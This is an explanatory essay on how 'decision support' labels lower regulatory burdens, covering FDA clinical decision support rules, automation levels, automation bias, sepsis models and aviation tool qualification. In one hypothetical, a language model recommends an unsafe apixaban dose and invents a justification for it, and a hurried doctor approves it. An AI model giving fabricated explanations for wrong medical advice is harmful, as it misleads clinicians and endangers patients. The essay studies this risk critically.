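# Advisory-only AI and safety regulation: how "decision support" labels lower the burden in medicine, aviation, finance and space operations

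## What an advisory label is and what it changes

An advisory label is a developer's or user's claim that a software system only recommends and a person decides, where that claim affects which rules apply. Software that informs a person's decision is called decision support, and doctors, pilots, bankers and spacecraft controllers all use it. Safety rules often impose lighter duties on decision support than on software that acts by itself, and some exempt it altogether.

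Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can fall outside the requirements for medical devices, but the same program cannot if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Both programs display an estimate, and the maker of either could add that a doctor makes the final decision. The time available to the doctor probably explains the different treatment. The agency reasons elsewhere in the guidance that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have enough time to check the basis for a recommendation.

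If a program is classified as a device, its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before the first sale. FDA applies enforcement discretion to the long-range program, which means it has said it does not intend to enforce requirements that legally apply. FDA could withdraw this relief by revising the guidance.

### Recommending, deciding and acting

Software recommends when it offers options, a ranking or a warning that has no effect until a person responds to it. It decides when its output determines which option takes effect. It acts when it carries out the option, for example by placing an order or moving a valve. Deciding and acting can be split between software and a person. A bank's system may decide to refuse an applicant a loan while a clerk sends the letter, and an infusion pump delivers a dose that a nurse chose.

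Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, place these on a scale. The best-known version has ten levels and comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, contains nearly the same list. From lowest to highest, with the division of labour that each level implies:

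| Level | What the system does | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Person decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person decides and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person decides and acts |
| 5 | Executes an option once the user approves | Person decides, system acts |
| 6 | Gives the user a limited time to veto, then executes | System decides and acts, unless the person steps in |
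| 7 | Executes, then informs the user | System decides and acts |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the user on request | System decides and acts |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the user if it determines a need | System decides and acts |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | System decides and acts |

Levels 2 to 4 are advice in the everyday sense, though a doctor who sees a full list of treatments has more left to decide than one who sees a single suggestion. The word "advice" fits level 5 less well. The person still decides, so a vendor can fairly call the system advisory, but after one click the machine carries out the step itself. Doing it by hand might have given the person a second chance to notice a mistake.

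Parasuraman and colleagues also applied the scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can rate high on one and low on another. Software that reads a scan, weighs the findings and proposes a diagnosis automates nearly all of the analysis, even if it leaves every action to the radiologist. The phrase "only recommends" accurately describes the software's role in the last steps but doesn't cover the earlier ones.

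The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* contains the objection that levels of automation falsely assume that more automation must mean less control for the user. Drivers who can choose whether to use automatic parking have both automation and control. Regulators still think in such levels. In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper includes a possible framework with two risk axes. One axis runs from non-directive information through action-directing information to supervised and then fully autonomous action, according to a consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A developer could sell software at either of the first two levels as advice.

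The same FAA chapter includes a design rule that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. The rule seems sensible as engineering, but it is a problem for anyone who treats "advisory" as a sign of low risk, because designers who follow it will put advisory systems where mistakes would do the most harm.

### Function, stated purpose and use

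"It only recommends" can describe what the software does technically, what its maker says it is for, or how people use it. These meanings are easy to confuse, and a system can be advisory in one sense but not in another.

An inspector with access to the product can establish its technical function by checking whether the output goes to a screen or straight into an ordering system.

A product's intended use is the purpose its developer states in instructions, marketing and technical documents (the EU term is "intended purpose"). Many regimes classify software by intended use, so identical hardware can change category when the wording changes. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a smart watch that assesses sleep quality, heart rate and blood pressure. FDA treats the watch as a general wellness product unless the company implies a medical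 or clinical use. Regulators have a good reason to rely on the stated purpose, since they often have to classify a product before anyone has used it, but the weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the statement.

Actual use can differ greatly from both. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, warned that people with diabetes who cannot get proper care may base clinical decisions on cheap over-the-counter glucose monitors, regardless of the fine print on the box. Professionals' use can differ too. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether medical AI will really work as it is usually described, with systems advising and professionals deciding. Its example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has examined a patient with chest pain and, following the department's guideline, consults a newly bought AI system for diagnosis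 and treatment advice. The decision is formally hers, but with other patients waiting and a system she trusts, she may do little more than pass on its answer.

Human review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. A researcher testifying to Canadian members of parliament called this "quasi-automation", in which someone looks at the machine's output for three to five seconds and the organisation then describes the result as a human decision (transcript on openparliament.ca). The researcher's test for meaningful involvement was whether the person has enough time, training and support to understand the decision.

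### Necessary and corrective involvement

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are common in this field but notoriously loose. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it produces one by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

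A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. At level 5 of the older scale, the system waits for approval. At level 6, it goes ahead once the veto period runs out. Baum and Laux place the real break here, where the kind of human role changes, though on the scale it is just one more step. Elapsed time matters less than it may seem. If an office releases a day's decisions only after a reviewer approves the batch, the reviewer is still a gate, however slow or routine the approval.

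An advisory label implies that a human acts as a gate, so that the system's output takes effect only if that person approves it. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and always does, fits that description without preventing any errors. For oversight, Baum and Laux require a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. They argue that a well-designed corrective role may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. If they are right, having a system recommend instead of act does not by itself add safety.

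The human's role can also vary within one product. In their example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which makes the driver a gate, but picks its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a switch. It brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand. A single label for the whole car would hide these differences. FDA classifies individual software functions, so one medical product can contain both exempt and regulated parts.

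A person who acts as a gate between a system's output and its effect may or may not be judging independently. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a computed risk score alongside separate legal reasoning with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. The judge could in principle reach the same view without the score, but the surgeon could not make the same judgment without the display. Long use of a system can make even the first kind of judgment less clearly independent. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the warning system's models, even when the clinician overrides it. This matters for any rule that depends on independent review, meaning a person's own check of the basis for a recommendation before acting on it.

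### Automation bias

The main psychological objection to advisory labels is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers described it first, and others later documented it in clinical decision support. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

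*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which medical students made both commission and omission errors. The students worked through lists of medicines in a simulated prescribing system that sometimes gave wrong alerts, with a reliable drug reference at hand. They made a commission error when they left out a medicine that was safe for the patient after an alert warned against it, and an omission error when they prescribed one that was dangerous for the patient and no alert appeared.

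Omission errors are the harder of the two to reconcile with the idea of an adviser whose suggestions a person accepts or rejects. When the system misses a danger, the user has no recommendation to review and must look for a problem that nobody has mentioned. Looking at the right information does not always help either. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing everything they needed to refute it. Time pressure makes these problems worse, and FDA gives this as a reason for treating software for urgent decisions more strictly.

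### Why legislators favour an exemption

The case for lighter rules starts with the fact that the professional is already regulated. A doctor needs a licence, and can lose it or face a lawsuit over a bad decision. If the doctor really does make the decision, regulating the software too may add little, just as textbooks don't need a licence. The US exemption follows this logic closely. It covers recommendations to health care professionals, whom FDA defines as people with a licence, registration or certification to administer health care. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers remains a device.

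The other argument concerns the burden of review before sale. The US exemption for clinical decision support comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act Seen as Status Quo for CDS Software* reported the argument of Marsha Blackburn, then a member of the House of Representatives, that the software provisions would focus FDA on the products with the greatest risk to patients, give developers certainty and avoid stifling innovation. Marty Makary, FDA commissioner at the time of the January 2026 revision, gave similar reasons a decade later, saying that it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts. Covington, a law firm, did not see the revision as a fundamental deregulatory shift. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026),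 from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes a move to a more hands-off approach and notes that more products can now reach the market without FDA review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, told FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment.

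Patients lose something while a good system waits for approval, since correct alerts sharply reduced missed errors in the prescribing experiment. But this is an argument for sparing any low-risk software the delay, including software that acts. Only the argument that a professional makes the final decision applies specifically to advice, and it depends on the professional doing some real checking.

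### How the regimes differ

Each field attaches the line to a different concept:

- US medical device law turns on independent review, and so on whether the developer means the professional to be able to check the basis for a recommendation.
- Aviation authorities require tool qualification, a process of showing that a development or verification tool deserves trust, when nobody separately checks the tool's output.
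- Financial law runs the other way and regulates advice itself, so a personal recommendation can trigger duties even though the client makes the decision.
- In space operations the line follows command authority, the power to send instructions to a spacecraft as opposed to proposing them.
- EU data protection law restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", while the EU AI Act has a test of material influence, which asks whether a system's output affects the outcome of a decision enough to count as high-risk.

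## Independent review: when clinical software escapes US device rules

The Cures Act exemption for clinical decision support, now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, removes some software functions from the legal definition of a medical device. A function must meet all four criteria to be exempt. Most of the case for the exemption depends on criterion 4, independent review, because it is the only one that concerns what the doctor can check.

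### What a developer avoids

A device's developer may have to obtain full approval for the riskiest products, or clearance for others, usually by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) summarises FDA's draft guidance on submissions for AI-enabled devices, which covers eight subjects, from model description to cybersecurity. FDA recommends keeping test data separate from training data and generally taking it from different clinical sites. For software that helps physicians read images, FDA may also want to know whether they do at least as well with the software as without it.

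The developer of an exempt function does none of this for FDA and has no application to file. It decides for itself that the product meets the criteria.

Congress exempted the software on the assumption that a professional can check it, but exempt software does not undergo the kind of study that would show whether professionals actually do. FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets criterion 4.

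### The four criteria

Criterion 1 bars exempt software from acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system such as an electrocardiograph. FDA uses "pattern" to mean repeated or sequential measurements, so the software may analyse a single blood glucose result from a laboratory but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. FDA counts five consecutive intervals between heartbeats, taken from heart-monitor data in a patient's record, as a pattern, but it lets exempt software analyse a lung patient's average number of steps per day. The software may also work from a radiologist's written report on a scan, as long as it doesn't analyse the scan.

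Under Criterion 2, the software's input must be medical information about the patient or general medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. In 2022 FDA limited patient information to the kind that normally comes up in a clinical conversation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unclear what that covered. FDA now also allows other information if well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines, support its relevance.

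Under criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. FDA interprets this as covering software that informs or influences the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A list of treatment options, even a ranked one, meets the criterion, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. Most of the dispute since 2022 has been about that phrase, which comes from FDA and does not appear in the statute.

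Criterion 4 requires the developer to intend that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating an individual patient. Because the criterion concerns the developer's intention, an exempt product stays exempt even if a doctor never looks at the basis. The criterion also rules out only primary reliance, so professionals may still rely on the recommendations to a considerable degree.

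### The power to withdraw the exclusion

None of the four criteria asks how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt someone. Severity comes in further down, in section 520(o)(3). In the statute's text, which govinfo publishes, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can make an excluded function a device again on finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish a proposed order with the evidence for the finding, allow at least 30 days for comment, and then issue a final order that identifies the function. The factors to consider are:

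- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software did not perform as intended
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's clinical judgement
- whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the recommendation
- who will use the software, and in what setting

This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the developer of a device that needs approval must produce evidence of safety before the first sale. Here the government must gather evidence that a product is dangerous, even though it never reviewed the product and device law doesn't require the developer to report injuries. FDA's 2026 guidance mentions the power in a footnote and names no software that has lost its exclusion this way, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the government has not used it. FDA also keeps its authority over software that meets the criteria for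 class III, the highest-risk class of device.

### The 2022 guidance and the petition against it

FDA once planned to give severity a much larger role. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) reports that the draft guidance made a function's regulatory status depend mainly on its level of risk and devoted 15 pages to the framework. The final version of September 2022 cut that discussion to one short paragraph, moving away from the international risk matrix for medical software and from grading by consequence, as in the EU's Rule 11.

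FDA relied instead on a narrow reading of criterion 3. According to *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, by the law firm King & Spalding, software failed the criterion if it gave a risk score for a disease, if its recommendation was time-critical, or if it offered one option instead of several. The firm objected that the statute requires only that the software support or provide recommendations. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Trade Group Pushes Back* notes that the new reading brought more predictive tools under device rules, including software that alerts staff to a possible stroke or sepsis.

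The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA in February 2023 to rescind the guidance. It wanted FDA to accept that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency alone doesn't make software a device. FDA denied the petition on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. According to Ropes & Gray, FDA defended its position partly by arguing that Congress wrote "recommendations" in the plural and that each word Congress chose should have a meaning. FDA answered the complaint about innovation by saying that innovation is "meaningless" without assurance that the devices are safe and effective. The same day, it denied another petition, which argued that the guidance violated the First Amendment by restricting physicians' professional speech.

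The grammatical argument seems weak. A program that gives one recommendation to each of a thousand patients has provided recommendations, and under a general rule for interpreting US statutes, plural words include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. A better argument available to FDA was that a doctor who sees only one option can simply agree with it instead of having to compare several.

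Critics answered that FDA's rule would produce fake comparisons. Frier Levitt, another law firm, reports the complaint that developers had to build "artificial choice" into tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best path. Covington also thought developers seemed to need a list for every scenario, including those with only one appropriate option. On the ten-level scale of automation, padding the list moves software down from level 4 (one suggestion) to level 3 (a few options). The doctor nominally has more to decide, but the extra options aren't worth considering, and a hurried doctor might pick one.

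### The revisions of January 2026

A year after denying the petition, FDA loosened its positions in revised guidance, which it issued on January 6, 2026, without a comment period. Health Law Advisor, a blog by the law firm that had filed the petition, described the change as ironic because the agency had defended those positions so recently.

FDA did not adopt the petitioners' reading. It still considers a specific output to fail criterion 3, but its new policy is to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes such software as potentially non-device, but FDA's text supports Gonzalez and Newberger, who explain that the software remains a device that FDA is choosing not to regulate.

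Covington points out that FDA has not explained how a developer should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". In one of FDA's examples, the software presents several possible diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The lack of explanation may matter here because the software itself has to assess how probable the alternatives are. If it wrongly rules them out, the doctor sees a single diagnosis when a list would have helped.

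FDA treated risk scores similarly. It deleted its 2022 statement that they fail criterion 3, without saying that they pass, and listed several as examples of enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

FDA also moved urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4. In 2022 it did not count time-critical advice as a recommendation, whereas it now treats urgency as an obstacle to independent review. The lawyers at both firms expect little practical change, since the same products remain devices and urgent software fails both criteria in many of FDA's examples. But the new position is easier to defend, because urgent advice is still a recommendation, even if the doctor may have no chance to check it.

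Cooley criticises FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004, published by an aeronautics institute before smartphones were common. That article is weak support on its own, but other evidence also supports the concern, including the prescribing experiment with medical students.

The January 29 revision was a small correction that removed leftover references to time-critical decisions. FDA had withdrawn its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device on January 7, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, but the revised text still lists a document with that title among FDA's existing policies.

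### What the paired examples turn on

FDA illustrates the single-recommendation policy by describing software that it does not intend to regulate, then changing one or two details so that the software becomes a device it does intend to regulate.

| Software under enforcement discretion | Change that brings FDA oversight | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Adds genomic data with no established relevance | Input data |
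| The same cardiovascular software | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections | Input data |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Input data and urgency |
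| The same transplant software | Adds medical images, genomic data or other sources not well understood for this use | Input data |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does so for acute back pain after trauma, where immediate treatment may be necessary | Urgency |

The outcomes in the two cardiovascular examples are almost equally severe. A heart attack is as dangerous next year as tomorrow, and a patient whose long-range risk the software underestimates may go without preventive treatment for years. The examples differ in how much time there is to check the software's output. FDA does not say where the cutoff falls between 24 hours and the indefinite future, and Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell either.

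Either program in the antibiotic pair could do the same harm by recommending the wrong drug, since a patient with a serious infection can die if the antibiotic is ineffective. The regulated version might be more accurate, because it has more evidence about the bacteria. One reason to treat it differently anyway is that its errors are harder for doctors to catch. A doctor can compare a recommendation with symptoms and past prescriptions, but few could look at raw spectroscopy data and notice that the software had misread it.

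The transplant software under enforcement discretion helps plan before the operation by estimating whether a patient will be alive in a year. A wrongly pessimistic estimate could weigh against surgery the patient needs. FDA relies on the clinicians and the patient to discuss the estimate before acting on it. The regulated version instead uses live measurements during a crisis, when there is less time for discussion.

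The back pain pair comes closest to a distinction based on severity, because trauma can involve worse injuries than chronic pain. However, FDA's stated reason is the possible need for immediate intervention.

FDA's other examples show how little its exemption can depend on the severity of a possible mistake. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, using a database of clinical studies, can be exempt if it shows the oncologist the studies and how they match the patient. Software that diagnoses a sinus infection from the sound of a cough is a device because it analyses a signal, even though a mistake with chemotherapy would usually be far worse. The distinction makes sense only as a judgement about whether clinicians can check the software's output, so its soundness depends on how well oncologists actually check it.

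### Can a clinician review the basis of a language model's answer?

Criterion 4 fits software that compares a patient's details with a published guideline. It is harder to apply to a large language model, which composes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. FDA's 2026 guidance names "AI/ML techniques" once, as an approach that a developer might disclose, but never explains how a chatbot for clinicians could qualify. Lawyers at both firms complained that the guidance does not mention AI, which is nearly right.

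Xu (2026) argues in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that these models fail the independent-review requirement. An answer is based on a series of probability calculations that no clinician can usefully inspect, and any explanation the model writes afterwards is just more output. A citation may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim, and a clinician can discover this only by looking up the source. The presentation also tends to hide how uncertain the answer is. Xu's article is theoretical and contains no experiment on how often clinicians miss such errors.

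Xu illustrates the problem with a hypothetical 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. The doctor asks a language model for a dose of the blood thinner apixaban. The prescribing information calls for 2.5 mg twice daily if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model recommends 5 mg, with a fabricated explanation of why the reduction doesn't apply, and the doctor, short of time, approves it. The patient then has a severe haemorrhage.

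The same case suggests FDA's best reply. The doctor did not need to see inside the model to catch the mistake, because the dosing rule was on the drug's label and the patient's details were in the record. FDA's recommendations for criterion 4 concern a basis of this kind, which a clinician can look up. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the purpose of the product, the intended user and the patient population
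- the inputs it needs, with their relevance and quality requirements
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- for each patient, the relevant facts and any gaps, such as missing or unexpected values

These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. Developers can take another approach if it also lets the professional review the basis for the software's output.

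The reply is persuasive for a narrow tool. A language model that retrieves a passage from a named guideline, displays it beside the patient's results and flags a missing blood test could satisfy FDA even though nobody can follow its calculations. The reply is much less persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot. FDA's examples of failure include software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published summary performance figures. FDA still classifies it as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the validation data or the variables that influenced each recommendation. The developer of a model trained on much of the internet would struggle to provide even as much information as the mammogram software's developer did.

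Another of FDA's examples of software that fails the independent-review test ranks treatments for depression without giving the full study reports or showing which studies best match the patient. A language model that links to its sources could do better, provided the sources support what it tells the doctor, but someone has to open them to find out. Checking every source takes time, so clinicians who save a lot of time with the tool probably aren't checking them all. FDA's recommendations can make review possible, but they can't resolve this conflict between checking sources and saving time.

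A developer can also submit the product for clearance and limit what the language model does. FDA cleared such a product, made by UpDoc, in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, supervised by a clinician. Yet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's product may not have been on sale, or MedTech Dive may not have counted its conversational layer as such a use. General-purpose chatbots have no fixed protocol of this kind, and researchers have induced them to give device-like advice.

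### Sepsis prediction with and without FDA review

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, distributed a model that uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals used the model without FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and random guessing would achieve 0.5. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

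In April 2024, the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava et al., 2024) reported an area under the curve of 0.81 in external validation.

Prenosis tested its software on patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection, whereas the Michigan study covered hospital patients in general, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.81 does not measure the effect of regulation. The timing of the evidence is a more useful comparison. FDA examined the ImmunoScore's performance before authorising it, while independent researchers published the poor results for Epic's model when it was already in wide use. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

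The relaxation of January 2026 does not extend to these tools. FDA still lists software as a device if it analyses patient information to detect sepsis and alerts a professional, reasoning that such software gives a specific output and supports time-critical decisions. But guidance is not binding, and listing a type of software as a device does not remove products from hospitals, so a hospital can be using a sepsis alarm that FDA considers a device but has never reviewed. In early 2025 Ropes & Gray could not predict whether FDA would enforce the rules more actively against decision support that departs from the guidance.

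### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

FDA's guidance page still listed the January 2026 version as final in September. The main development since January is FDA's August 18 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change.

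The paper would nevertheless bring severity back by grading the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, as well as the activity a function performs (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high, even though both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. FDA would also disregard disclaimers, since adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive.

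This framework applies only to devices, though, and the paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this first among its open questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants FDA to leave out software that falls outside the statutory definition of a device. Under that approach, exempt software that ranks chemotherapy drugs would stay exempt however serious its mistakes might be. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Covington expects that formal policy could take several months or years, since FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and led to key guidance only years later.

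## Verified output: tool qualification and advisory systems in aviation

Clinical software can fall outside medical device rules if its developer intends doctors to be able to check its recommendations. Aviation's rules on software tools, the programs engineers use to build or test aircraft software, are stricter because someone must actually do the checking. A tool needs no approval of its own if engineers verify everything it produces; otherwise, they have to show that it is reliable.

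That rule does not cover systems that advise pilots in flight. The assurance required for those depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do, whether the system flies the aircraft or only displays information. A promise that a person will check the output can therefore remove a requirement for a software development tool, but would not do so for a cockpit system.

### Design assurance levels

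Both kinds of assurance start from the design assurance level, which grades how carefully developers must build a piece of airborne software. Safety engineers work out what could happen if a function failed, including by giving wrong information, and the worst outcome sets the level. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, from the US standards organisation RTCA.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
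|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 |

DO-178C has no objectives for level E software, whose failure would not affect safety. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with US airworthiness rules. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it should meet every objective for the software's level.

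These levels are not failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a hardware component will break, but EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explains in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that safety assessments do not quantify software reliability. These assessments rely on disciplined development to keep the risk of errors low enough. A faulty tool can undermine that discipline unnoticed, so the tools need rules too.

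### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard requires. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify it. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level for a particular tool depends on the assurance level of the aircraft software and on which of three criteria applies:

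- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the step that the tool performs.

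Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, sets out the resulting levels:

| | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that could miss a fatal error in level A software can require only TQL-5, the same as for level D. According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, this is because DO-178C requires several filters for errors, so a later one may catch what the tool missed. If a team uses the tool's results to justify removing another filter, it loses some of that protection, and the tool must meet TQL-4 for levels A and B.

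Pothon's example of a criterion 3 tool is a program that checks whether source code follows the project's coding standard. Once the team has qualified the program, they can stop checking for compliance by hand, but qualifying it does not let them skip anything else.

At TQL-5, the team writes down what it needs the tool to do, installs it in its working environment and tests whether it meets those needs. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that it meets its own requirements. The work required at TQL-1 is close to that for level A software itself. Pothon notes that if a supplier can't provide the evidence for TQL-4, the team may qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the extra credit. In practice, the team then has to carry out the check it had hoped to drop.

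A tool is qualified for a particular use in a particular project. Suppliers sell kits containing their share of the evidence, but Rapita Systems warns that qualification generally does not cover every feature of a tool. Because qualification depends on how the tool is used, an advisory label has limited value. A medical product's stated intended use affects how it is regulated, but a toolmaker's statement that its product only assists engineers does not remove the need for qualification if the engineers don't check the output.

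The older DO-178B put all verification tools in a single category. For level A software, the FAA's circular now assigns a verification tool to TQL-4 if criterion 2 applies and to TQL-5 if criterion 3 applies. The tool's code can be identical in both cases.

### An AI assistant on level A software

A company writing level A software for a flight-control computer could have its engineers use an AI coding assistant in four ways. Depending on the use, the qualification burden would range from nothing to TQL-1.

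In the simplest case, the assistant drafts code and the engineers put each draft through every review, analysis and test that DO-178C requires. The assistant needs no qualification because the argument for the software's safety never depends on the draft being correct. The company saves time on writing the code but not on verifying it.

The engineers might instead use the assistant to look for errors in code that people wrote. If they still carry out all the required checks themselves, the assistant again needs no qualification. But if they stop checking the code against the coding standard by hand because the assistant reports no violations, criterion 3 applies and the assistant must be qualified to TQL-5.

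The company could also use the assistant's results to drop a different check. For instance, if the assistant analyses the code for numbers too large for the computer to store, the company might cut some of the tests that feed the software abnormal inputs. Criterion 2 would then apply, which means TQL-4 for level A software.

Finally, if the company loaded the assistant's code into the aircraft without the required verification, the assistant would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1.

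A large language model is very unlikely to achieve TQL-1 under the present standard, because nobody can trace its billions of learned values back to written requirements. TQL-5 looks more achievable, at least for a narrow task, because the team tests the tool mostly without examining its internals. But a model can answer the same question differently on different days, and providers update their models. The FAA's circular calls for an impact analysis when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, so the company would probably have to freeze one version of the model.

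The error-finding use is the easiest to misjudge, because the dangerous output is a clean report on faulty code. Engineers can examine every warning and reject the false ones, which may feel like a full review of the assistant's output. But to verify a clean report, someone has to inspect the code again, so the assistant saves no work. The medical students in the prescribing experiment faced the same difficulty when a dangerous drug triggered no alert.

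### What an engineer's review has to show

An engineer's review of a tool's output removes the need to qualify the tool only if the review amounts to the verification that DO-178C already requires and covers all the output the company uses. For level A code, the team must also run tests based on the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. The tests must show that each condition in a logical decision can change the result by itself.

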